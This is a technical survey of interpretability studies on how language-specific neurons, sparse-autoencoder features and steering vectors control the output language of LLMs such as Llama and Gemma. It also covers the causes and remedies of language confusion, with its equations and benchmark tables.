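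A further test supports the idea that leaving English is the obstacle. Setting LAPE's Chinese neurons to their Chinese level made Llama-3.1-8B write Chinese in 65 to 91% of cases when the text was in Japanese, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Spanish or French, but never when it was in English. This problem would barely affect the averages in *Language Arithmetics*, because English was only one of 21 source languages.

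Activating language-specific neurons doesn't reliably change the output language in every model. In the Chinese-focused Qwen3-4B, activating the neurons identified by LAPE switched the output from English to Chinese in 90% of cases and to Japanese in 99%. The switch worked in only 25% of cases for French and at most 4% for Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian.

Switching a model's output to Chinese or Japanese also depends on the neurons these languages share. With only single-language neurons, the distribution-aware method switched Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese in 0% of cases and to Japanese in 6%. Adding the multi-language neurons raised these rates to 89% for Chinese and 96% for Japanese.

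There is weaker evidence that the positive group makes the model write in English. The paper notes that these models often fall back on English, which makes it an easy target, and LAPE's 61 neurons reach 0.97 even though patching them barely affects the model's predictions on English text. Much of the success could therefore come from suppressing the source language. But suppression alone wouldn't explain why changing 68 positive English neurons gave 0.96 and changing 68 negative ones gave 0.43. A run that suppressed only the source language and left the English neurons unchanged would show how much changing them adds.

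The division between the two groups isn't absolute either. In Kojima and colleagues' unprompted test with XGLM, setting the 1,000 units that ranked *lowest* for English to their English level raised the share of English texts from 40% to 77%, while setting the top 1,000 raised it to 62%. Keeping the activation of neurons that respond to other languages low can therefore help a model produce English, as the 0.71 for the negative group also suggests.

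### Can a single neuron do it?

All of these interventions change dozens to thousands of neurons at once, but changing one neuron is enough to alter some of a model's choices other than language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 by a factor between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

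The study found no neuron with that kind of control over the output language when it had the model name opposites in several languages.

Its descriptions of individual neurons suggest why. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 is strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 13476 in the same layer is positive at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages, such as the German "werden". Both neurons separate English from other languages only in certain grammatical positions. Forcing either one to a fixed value would favour particular kinds of words as well as a language, and would have little effect on the rest of the sentence.

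The search was better suited to finding a neuron that keeps a model writing in its current language than one that could switch it to another. It considered neurons that contributed to the answer the model was already giving, and it changed them by multiplication, which has no effect on a neuron at zero. It would have missed a Chinese neuron that is inactive on an English prompt for both reasons. Ruling out a single controlling neuron would require setting each candidate in turn to its typical level for another language and checking what the model writes.

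## How do neurons compare with learned features and steering vectors?

Researchers can also control a model's output language with features learned by a sparse autoencoder, or with a vector added to the residual stream. In most tests so far, a simple steering vector changes the language about as reliably as intervening on neurons does, or somewhat more reliably. A few well-chosen features can match the vector. Naming the language in the prompt works better than all these methods for some models and tasks but fails badly for others.

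### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps for a residual-stream vector $x$ as follows:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

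The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations, $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a constant plus the sum of all $f_i d_i$. In the simplest version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

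The penalty pushes most features to zero on any one token. Other versions keep only the $k$ highest activations, or set every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* automated this for Llama-3.2-1B. One language model described each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

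Superposition is the main reason to expect features to be cleaner than neurons. An autoencoder can give Korean text and academic citations separate features even if they share a neuron, so researchers can switch off one without the other. But this separation isn't guaranteed. In Llama-3.2-1B, a "Japanese" feature in layer 8 is also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and a "Turkish" feature in layer 10 responds to verb endings in Romance languages. Features also describe only the reconstruction $\hat x$, so they miss whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

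### Finding a language's features

Deng and colleagues used existing autoencoders for the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model family. They ran 100 sentences through each model in each of ten languages. Their measure of monolinguality is the feature's average activation $\mu_s^L$ on language $L$ minus its average on the other nine languages:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{K \neq L} \mu_s^K$$

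Feature 13788 in layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and less than 2 on each of the other seven languages. Its average over all nine languages other than Chinese is 1.10, so its monolinguality for Chinese, the difference between the two averages, is 15.4. For most languages, one feature in a layer has a much higher monolinguality than the rest.

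The measure can give a high score to a feature that two languages share. A feature with an average activation of 10 on both Spanish and Portuguese, and zero on every other language, would score 8.9 for each of the two. In six layers of the small Gemma model, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two for Spanish.

These features also respond to the language of the context. When Deng and colleagues put the beginning of a Spanish sentence before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. The changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

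*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* instead applies LAPE to features, using autoencoders trained on the output of each feed-forward layer. To count as specific to a language, a feature must be active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and it must fire less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features in Llama-3.2-1B, 540 qualified as specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these are in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages are mostly in the early and middle layers.

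Both methods need text in several languages. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, need text only in the target language. Their method has three steps:

1. Run about 100 sentences in the language through the model and keep every feature that is active in all of them.
2. Do the same with sequences of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.
3. Remove the features found in the second step from those found in the first.

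The second step finds features that respond to things like punctuation and spacing, which occur in any language. In Llama-3.1-8B, these make up nearly all the features from the first step, and usually fewer than five per language remain. They are most numerous in the earliest and latest layers, but the late ones are much more active.

English has very few such features. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts. The filter may also contribute, because random sequences drawn from a vocabulary with many English word pieces could activate English features. Besides Portuguese, Wong and colleagues analysed English, German, Polish and Chinese. None of these is a close relative of Portuguese, so the results don't show whether a "Portuguese" feature would also respond to Spanish.

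The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers added, so a feature found at one layer may have been computed in an earlier one. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced some features to their sources in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. Attention in layers 23 and 29 contributed strongly to the language features there. In layer 29, the same attention head contributed most for Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. The features in layers 30 to 33 mostly carried forward the output of layer 29.

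### Switching features off

Deng and colleagues removed a feature's direction from the residual stream at every token. With $\hat d$ as the direction scaled to length one, the new state is

$$x' = x - \hat d\,(\hat d^{\top} x)$$

Removing a language's top two features at a single layer raised the loss much more on that language than on others, though the size of the increase varied greatly between layers. In some layers, removing both French features raised the French loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Perhaps each feature can partly stand in for the other, so the model loses the signal only when both are gone. For Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

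Wong and colleagues found the same selectivity with their own features in Llama-3.1-8B, with larger effects in later layers. Removing the English features had almost no effect. Removing a feature's direction is a broader change than setting the feature to zero, because it also removes anything other features contribute along that direction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* directly compared features with LAPE neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. It suppressed all of a language's features at once by subtracting 0.2 times each one's highest activation, and did the same with the neurons. Suppressing the features raised perplexity mainly in the target language, while suppressing the neurons had a weaker and less selective effect. However, using the same multiplier doesn't make the two interventions equally strong, because the sets differ in size and in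 their highest activations.

The study also identified the language of a text by counting each language's active neurons or features. In Llama-3.2-1B, features did almost as well as the classifier fastText, while neurons did poorly. But in two sizes of Gemma 2, features and neurons were about equally good.

### Steering with a vector or a few features

A difference-of-means vector requires no search for neurons or features. Researchers average the residual stream at one layer over text in the target language, subtract the average for the source language, and add the result while the model writes:

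$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\bar x_{\text{target}} - \bar x_{\text{source}}}{\lVert \bar x_{\text{target}} - \bar x_{\text{source}} \rVert}$$

Whatever the two sets of text have in common cancels out in the subtraction. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Changing a single feature can also be enough to switch the language a model writes in. Chou and colleagues compared features on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and tested the three with the largest differences at each layer. They raised one feature at one layer of Gemma-2-9B while it continued English prompts. With the best choices of feature and layer, 98% of the continuations were in Chinese, 94% in Japanese, 89% in Spanish and 85% in French. Steering preserved the meaning best at around layers 29 to 36.

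Wong and colleagues compared several methods on translation from English into twelve languages. As in the test by Kojima and colleagues, the prompt didn't name the target language, except in the prompting baseline. The score multiplies language accuracy by the BLEU score of the outputs in the right language:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the language | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
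| A few features chosen with the random-token filter | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Difference of means, applied only when source-language features are active | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Difference of means over all features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |

The selected features do slightly better than the plain vector, and both do much worse than prompting. In a second test, the models read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in another language. Average word overlap with the correct answer was only 10.8 for prompting, compared with 19.4 for the selected features and 18.9 for the plain vector. The prompted models almost always answered in English. Wong and colleagues suggest that the long English passage outweighed the instruction.

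In the fourth method in the table, Deng and colleagues used language features to decide when to add an ordinary steering vector. At each token, they added it only if the top features of the source language were active. They applied this gated vector at three consecutive layers and compared it with an ungated vector at one layer. Averaged over nine languages, the gated vector raised the success rate from 84% to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 84% to 88% in Gemma-2-9B, but left it at about 89% in the smallest model. It also did less damage to predictions on text in other languages.

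Wong and colleagues found that gating helped slightly in Llama but hurt considerably in Gemma 3. Their prompts were in English, which tends to have weak language features, so the gate may often have stayed closed.

### A common test for steering methods

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions, each in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. The questions ask for explanations, reasoning, opinions, creative writing and professional writing. For each target language, the model receives all 2,240 questions and has to answer in that language.

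The first measure, language forcing, is language accuracy as judged by fastText. The second is relevance. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for content and coherence, with instructions to ignore its language. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{forcing} \cdot \text{relevance}}{\text{forcing} + \text{relevance}}$$

A method that leaves the model unchanged may get high relevance but a low overall score. For example, the difference-of-means vector for Tibetan had a forcing rate of 4.5% and relevance of 79.1%, for a score of 8.5. Even a model that always answers in the language of the question gets a forcing rate of 3.1%, because 70 of the 2,240 questions are already in the target language.

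These are the main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Forcing | Relevance | Published score | Mean of the 32 language scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, layer 20 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 81.9 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Prompt, instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 63.7 |
| Prompt, instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
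| Direction from a trained classifier, layer 20 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| Difference of means over autoencoder features, layer 25 | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 37.6 |

The published score combines the average forcing rate with the average relevance. The last column instead averages the scores of the individual languages, as Gurgurov and colleagues do for their second model. This method lowers every score slightly and reverses the ranking of the two prompts, but the vector still scores highest.

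The vector scores higher than the neurons in 23 languages and lower in eight, and the two tie in Indonesian. The vector's largest lead is in Danish, where it scores 90.1 compared with 53.7 for the neurons. With the Danish neurons, only 38% of the answers were in Danish, yet relevance was 90%, so the model was writing sensible text in some other language. That language may often have been Norwegian, since 344 of the 412 Danish neurons are also Norwegian neurons. The Danish and Norwegian results account for over 40% of the vector's average lead.

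Prompting gives the best results in six languages:

| Target language | Difference of means | LAPE neurons | Better of the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 20.8 | 68.7 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 27.4 | 80.3 |
| Kazakh | 42.1 | 28.7 | 63.7 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 52.7 | 83.8 |
| Slovak | 77.7 | 65.9 | 83.5 |

Steering mostly fails in all of these languages except Slovak, even though the model has some ability to write them. When told in English to answer in Maltese, it did so 95% of the time, though the answers were often poor.

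Prompting scores only 7.1 when the target language is English. The instruction to respond in English produced English answers 3.7% of the time, barely more than the 3.1% from questions that were already in English. Leaving English out raises the mean for either prompt by only about 2 points. A bigger reason for the low average is that Llama often fails to follow the instruction for other languages too, including Korean and Persian.

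In the second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, the English instruction has the highest overall score, 90.2, compared with 84.2 for LAPE neurons and 83.1 for the vector, because this model follows the instruction 95% of the time. The comparison with prompting therefore depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions. The comparison also favours steering somewhat, since Gurgurov and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each steering method but tried only one wording of each prompt.

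*Language Arithmetics*, by some of the same researchers, had ranked neurons above a difference-of-means method. The ranking may depend on the layer and strength at which the vector is added, since a vector with an unsuitable setting for either could easily do worse than neurons. In Llama, a strength of 1 is enough in the early layers, where the score exceeds 80, but has little effect later. Layer 20 requires a strength of 5, which makes the text incoherent in the early layers. In Aya, neurons score slightly higher even after tuning.

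### Why the autoencoder vector does worse

Steering with an average over all features is closer to ordinary vector steering than it sounds. Gurgurov and colleagues encode the state, add a vector $\alpha u$ to its features, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, most of this cancels out:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}(f + \alpha u) + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat x) = x + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\,u$$

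The method therefore also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. If $u$ points along the difference between two languages' average features, the added vector points along the difference between their average reconstructions. With perfect reconstruction, this would be the same direction as the ordinary difference of means. So if the autoencoder vector does worse at the same layer and effective strength, the autoencoder must have lost or distorted part of the difference between the languages.

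*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) blames autoencoders trained mostly on English, together with a poor choice of layer. The study trained two sets of autoencoders with the same design, one on English Wikipedia and one on Wikipedia in 21 languages. It then asked Llama-3.1-8B for a translation in one language while steering it towards another. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the language it steered towards, with Llama Scope, an existing public set of autoencoders, for comparison:

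| Layer | Multilingual | English only | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 2.4 |
| 13 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Training on English alone is clearly not the main problem. The English-only autoencoders switch the language slightly more often at the best layers, and those trained on many languages give somewhat better translations. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 14, the two sets are nearly equal on both measures.

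Llama Scope's failure must have another cause. Wong and colleagues got their best Llama results from a few selected features of the same Llama Scope autoencoders, while averaging over all features scored only 4.7. So Llama Scope contains directions that control language, but averaging over all its features mixes them with others. The steering strength may also have been wrong, since *Multilingual Steering by Design* used one value for all three sets.

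The proposed rule for choosing a layer starts from a vector for each language and the correlations between these vectors. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix for $N$ languages. Its share of the total is

$$f_\ell = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k}$$

The share is 1 if all the language vectors point the same way and $1/N$ if they are uncorrelated. The rule selects layers where the share is about 0.5, so that languages are distinct but still have some structure in common. This gives layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma.

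Layers 13 and 15 offer a good compromise in Llama. At layer 6 the output language also changes often, but the translations are very poor. The evidence against later layers is weaker, because the study used a strength of 5 at every layer, while Gurgurov and colleagues found that later layers need stronger steering. In Gemma, the rule works for layer 14, but at layer 23 only 24% of the outputs are in the intended language. The study doesn't compare its method with an ordinary difference-of-means vector, so it doesn't show that better autoencoders would close the gap.

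### What steering costs

The benchmark's relevance score understates how much steering harms the relevance of answers, because it includes answers whose language never changed. The harm is easier to see in languages where steering nearly always works. The difference-of-means vector made Llama answer in Thai 99% of the time, with a relevance of 84.5, while an instruction in Thai worked 81% of the time, with a relevance of 92.3. But for Chinese, the vector's relevance was 95.9, about the same as for prompting.

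Activating neurons can reduce the relevance of answers more than adding a steering vector does. Activating the Korean neurons switched 95% of the answers to Korean, but relevance fell to 69.0, compared with 81.8 for the vector. Activating the Kazakh neurons switched 71% of the answers to Kazakh, with a relevance of only 17.9. Most of the Kazakh answers must have been useless, although the grading model may also struggle with Kazakh.

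Chou and colleagues report that steering preserves meaning about as well as letting the model write a second English answer. They measured how similar each output was to the English prompt and gave outputs in the wrong language a similarity of zero. This lowers the average for prompting more than for steering, because prompting produced the wrong language more often. Among outputs in the right language, the average similarity is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting, calculated by dividing the overall average by the success rate. Some of the gap may come from the prompted model translating or repeating the request instead of continuing it. The prompted model was also an instruction-tuned version of the steered one.

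Activation strength matters for features too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* activated all of a language's features in Llama-3.2-1B and found that higher strengths produced the target language more often but also produced more incoherent text. Some output was still orderly, such as computer code in which the model wrote the text inside the program in the target language and left the commands in English.

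### What a better steering method says about location

Steering worked best at layer 20 in Llama and layer 4 in Aya, although both models have 32 layers and most of their LAPE neurons are in the second half. A vector added at layer 4 passes through every later layer, so its success shows that some later layer responds to that direction. The best layer for steering therefore may not be where the model represents the language.

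The vector's lead over neurons doesn't show that neurons are unimportant either. In a model like Llama, the difference of means is the sum of the differences in the token vectors, in what attention has added and in what each neuron has added:

$$\bar x_{\text{target}} - \bar x_{\text{source}} = \Delta_{\text{tokens}} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \sum_j \Delta_j$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the difference in the average contribution $a_j v_j$ of neuron $j$, and the sum covers every neuron in the earlier layers. The vector therefore includes contributions from language-specific neurons, attention, and many neurons whose activity differs too little between languages for LAPE to select them. Later neurons may respond to the vector by raising the probability of words in the target language. A vector can steer better than a small set of neurons simply because it includes more of the language signal.

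Directions that identify a language well can still be poor at steering a model towards it. Gurgurov and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama's residual stream that recognised languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but steering along their directions scored only 48.6. Linear discriminant analysis, another way of separating languages, scored 23.6. This method divides the difference between languages by the variation within each language. Suppose two languages differ by 1 along one axis, where the variance is 1, and by 0.1 along another, where the variance is 0.001. The method gives these axes weights of 1 and 100, so its vector points almost entirely along the axis with the smaller difference. The vector is useful for telling the languages apart, but adding it mostly moves the model's state along an axis that later layers may not use to choose a language.

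## Why do models answer in the wrong language, and do these neurons explain it?

When a model switches to the wrong language, a word in the right language is usually among its top few candidates for the next token. The model either ranks a word from another language higher or samples one by chance. The best-documented cause of whole answers in the wrong language is instruction tuning done mostly in English. Some late-layer neurons contribute to the switch, but activating the intended language's neurons seldom prevents it.

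### Forms and measures

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, called the problem language confusion and described three forms of it. A model asked a question in Arabic may answer entirely in English, write some lines in English, or insert single English words into Arabic sentences. Their benchmark covers 15 languages and includes 2,600 prompts that should be answered in the language they are written in, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in a different language.

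They score the responses with two pass rates. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language, according to fastText. The word-level pass rate (WPR) takes only the responses that pass the line test and gives the share without stray words. If $R$ is the set of all responses, $E_L$ those with a wrong line and $E_W$ those with a wrong word:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

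If 20 of 100 responses contain a line in the wrong language and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray word, the LPR is 80% and the WPR is 95%. The word test is rough. In languages with a non-Latin script, it checks for English dictionary words, but in Latin-script languages it checks only for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a German sentence.

Other papers use different measures, sometimes under the same name. *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce language confusion, defines the word pass rate as the share of all words that are in the right script. If 10 of 100 responses each contain one word in the wrong script, and every response has 50 words, the rate is 90% by the original definition and 99.8% by TLPO's. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports separate error rates for tokens, lines and whole responses.

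### How common is it?

In 2024, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had an LPR of 46% when users wrote in the language they wanted the answer in. It scored 31% in German and 0% in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99%, about the same as GPT-4o. When users asked in English for an answer in another language, Llama 3.1 dropped to 81% and GPT-4o to 92%.

Instruction tuning explains much of Llama 3's problem. Marchisio and colleagues compared the two versions on six languages and found an LPR of 94.7% for the base model and 12.1% for the instruction-tuned one. They also tested the cause directly by tuning the base version of Cohere's Command R. Its LPR fell from 86.2% to 77.8% after tuning on English instructions alone, but rose to 98.3% when 10% of the instructions were in other languages.

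More recent tests mostly find stray words and characters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, had models translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They chose sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, and counted the responses with at least one character from the wrong script:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
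|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 12.1% |

Newer versions have replaced the commercial models in this table. The test also can't detect confusion between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

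Models can answer in the wrong language far more often when the prompt mixes languages. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, added distracting Hindi text to factual questions, and Llama-3.1-8B switched to Hindi's script in 58% of its responses. Of 148 switched responses to questions it had answered correctly without the distraction, 120 were still correct. The other models they tested declined to answer more often but didn't make more factual errors.

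### What happens at the switch

A confusion point is the position of the first token in an unintended language. Marchisio and colleagues found nine of them in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts. The model sampled each token from the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 75%. This set contained 3.56 tokens on average at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere, so the probability was typically spread over more tokens when the model switched languages. In one case, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token but had a 22% chance.

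If random sampling causes the switches, always choosing the most probable token should prevent most of them. It largely did in Command R, where the average WPR was 97.2%, compared with 86.5% at the most random setting tested.

In Qwen3-8B, however, the wrong-language token was the most probable one at 56.7% of confusion points. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of cases, but these percentages are consistent with 80 and 140 cases out of 141. Always taking the most probable token lowered the share of responses with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Many of this model's switches therefore happen because it gives the wrong token the highest probability.

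Part of that preference may come from the lengths of the output vectors. A token's score is the product of the final state $x$ and the token's output vector $e_w$, which depends on both length and direction:

$$e_w \cdot x = \lVert e_w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos(e_w, x)$$

Suppose the state has length 1. A Thai token with a cosine of 0.30 and an output vector of length 1 scores 0.30, while a Chinese token with a cosine of 0.27 and an output vector of length 1.2 scores 0.324. The Chinese token scores higher even though the Thai token's vector is closer in direction to the state. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have output vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens for languages in other non-Latin scripts.

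Zhang and colleagues say vector length explains only some errors, because English and Chinese tokens both tend to have long vectors and the model still confuses the two languages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS is another exception. None of its Chinese or Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, yet it wrote Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.38% of its responses to programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew.

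In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that when a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese, the value of its autoencoder feature for Chinese had risen, on average, over the preceding tokens. When they subtracted the feature's direction from the final layer's output just before the switch, switching became less common, while subtracting the English feature had little effect. Only the output step follows the final layer, so the subtraction acts directly on the scores of Chinese tokens. The experiment confirms that the feature promotes Chinese but doesn't explain why its value rose.

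### Neurons that push towards the wrong word

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) looked for the neurons that make the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B answer in the wrong language. At each point where the model switched to the wrong language, they first replaced its token with the one a multilingually tuned version would have written. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 39.9% to 73.3%, so a single token often determines the language of what follows.

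Nie and colleagues then used a refined version of the logit lens to read the model's layers. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers. In answers that stayed in the right language, tokens from that language overtook the English ones in the last few layers. This did not happen in confused answers, so they conclude that confusion comes from a failed transition in these layers. But they had grouped the answers by whether they came out in the right language, so the last layers were bound to differ. The difference may also begin in an earlier layer than the one where the lens first shows it.

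To find the neurons involved, they calculated how much each one raised the log-probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

$$\text{Imp}_j = \log p(w \mid x_{\text{mid}} + a_j v_j) - \log p(w \mid x_{\text{mid}})$$

The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The score is biased towards those layers because it measures a neuron's direct effect on the output vocabulary but not its effects through later layers.

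Nie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons to set to zero. The figures are averages over 14 languages other than English:

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Most often among the 300 highest-scoring | 35.8% |
| Highest total score | 67.1% |
| Largest fall in score after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |
| None, in the multilingually tuned model | 97.9% |

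The best set more than doubled the share of lines in the right language. The set chosen by frequency had no effect, so zeroing 100 influential neurons is not enough. Results also varied by language, from 97% in Portuguese to 50% in Japanese and 40% in Korean. Nie and colleagues say that the edited model matches multilingual tuning for most languages, but in their results it comes within five points for only Portuguese, Chinese and Italian.

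The edit slightly reduced accuracy on two classification tasks that require little writing, from 46.4% to 44.9% at judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 98.4% to 98.2% at recognising sentiment. The perplexity of the answers, measured with a separate model, improved from 25.8 to 21.8, but this comparison is hard to interpret because many of the original answers were in English and most of those after the edit were not. None of these measures tests whether the new answers are correct.

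These neurons differ from the language-specific neurons that LAPE and similar methods find. Nie and colleagues chose them because they promote the wrong token, usually an English one, at the moment of the error. The method's success suggests that removing this promotion of English can be enough to correct the language when the prompt is already in the intended language and words in that language rank close behind the English ones.

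### Activating the right language's neurons

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested the more usual intervention under practical conditions. Earlier successes at changing the output language came mostly from base models and prompts that didn't name a language. Xie and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models an English instruction that named the target language, followed by a question or news article in that language. They selected neurons with Kojima and colleagues' method and set 2,000 of them to their typical values for the target language.

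They report that this reduced wrong-language output by 0.83% on average. The changes in their results table are percentage points, but those 48 changes average 2.5 points. The table below averages them over the six languages:

| Model | Questions, before → after | Summaries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 21.2% → 16.5% | 76.5% → 72.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 16.0% → 13.0% | 24.7% → 29.5% |
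| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 4.0% → 1.7% | 1.2% → 1.7% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 25.8% → 17.7% | 45.7% → 42.2% |

Wrong-language output fell in 29 of the 48 combinations of model, task and language, rose in 13 and stayed the same in 6. About 70% of the total reduction came from BLOOMZ in Japanese, where the rate fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. Without these two results, the average reduction was only 0.8 percentage points.

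In March 2026, the same team published a Japanese version, *言語ニューロン介入は非目標言語の出力を抑制できるか？* (謝, 金 and colleagues, 2026). It contains the same results without Indonesian, so it isn't an independent replication. It reports an average reduction of 3.0%, which matches the average of these results in percentage points. It also includes a small comparison with LAPE on Llama 2 7B's summaries. Activating LAPE's neurons corrected the language of 0.1% of the Japanese summaries and none of the Chinese ones, compared with 1.6% and 1.0% for the method used in the main test.

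Llama 3 rarely used the wrong language under these conditions, so the intervention could improve little. Without it, the model already answered 93% of the Japanese questions in the right language. In Nie and colleagues' test, where the prompts were in Japanese but didn't name the language, only 17% of Llama 3's lines were in Japanese. The two tests used different questions and measures, but a gap this large suggests that an explicit instruction prevents much of the confusion.

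Activating the neurons changed little in Llama 2 7B's summaries, even though they had plenty of room to improve. Xie and colleagues found that the intervention usually made Japanese tokens more probable, but not the most probable. Because the model always chose the most probable token, the output stayed in the wrong language. The intervention also affected content. Among Llama 3's answers to the Japanese questions, 19% moved closer in meaning to the reference answer and 18% moved further away.

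The two neuron studies are compatible. Nie and colleagues weakened the wrong token, while Xie and colleagues strengthened tokens in the right language in general. Together they suggest that neurons selected because they respond to a language explain little of the confusion, and less than neurons selected where the errors occur. Testing both sets of neurons on the same prompts would show how much of this difference comes from the neurons rather than from the studies' different conditions.

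### What other remedies imply about the cause

Zhang and colleagues block tokens at the output without changing the model. Their gate, a small network, uses the model's final state to predict which families of script may come next, such as Latin script or the Chinese and Japanese scripts. They trained it on the model's own top predictions, after dividing each token's score by the length of its output vector.

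In Qwen3-8B, the gate reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality stayed the same. A gate trained without the length correction left stray Latin letters in 6.2% of translations. The gate's only input is the model's final state, so that state must usually contain enough information to identify the right script. At least some of the confusion therefore arises in the last step, when the model turns that state into token scores.

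The gate can't separate English from Spanish, because both use Latin script. It also blocks some legitimate mixing of scripts. In a test where Latin letters were sometimes appropriate, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing them from 46% to 26%, below the 38% in the reference translations.

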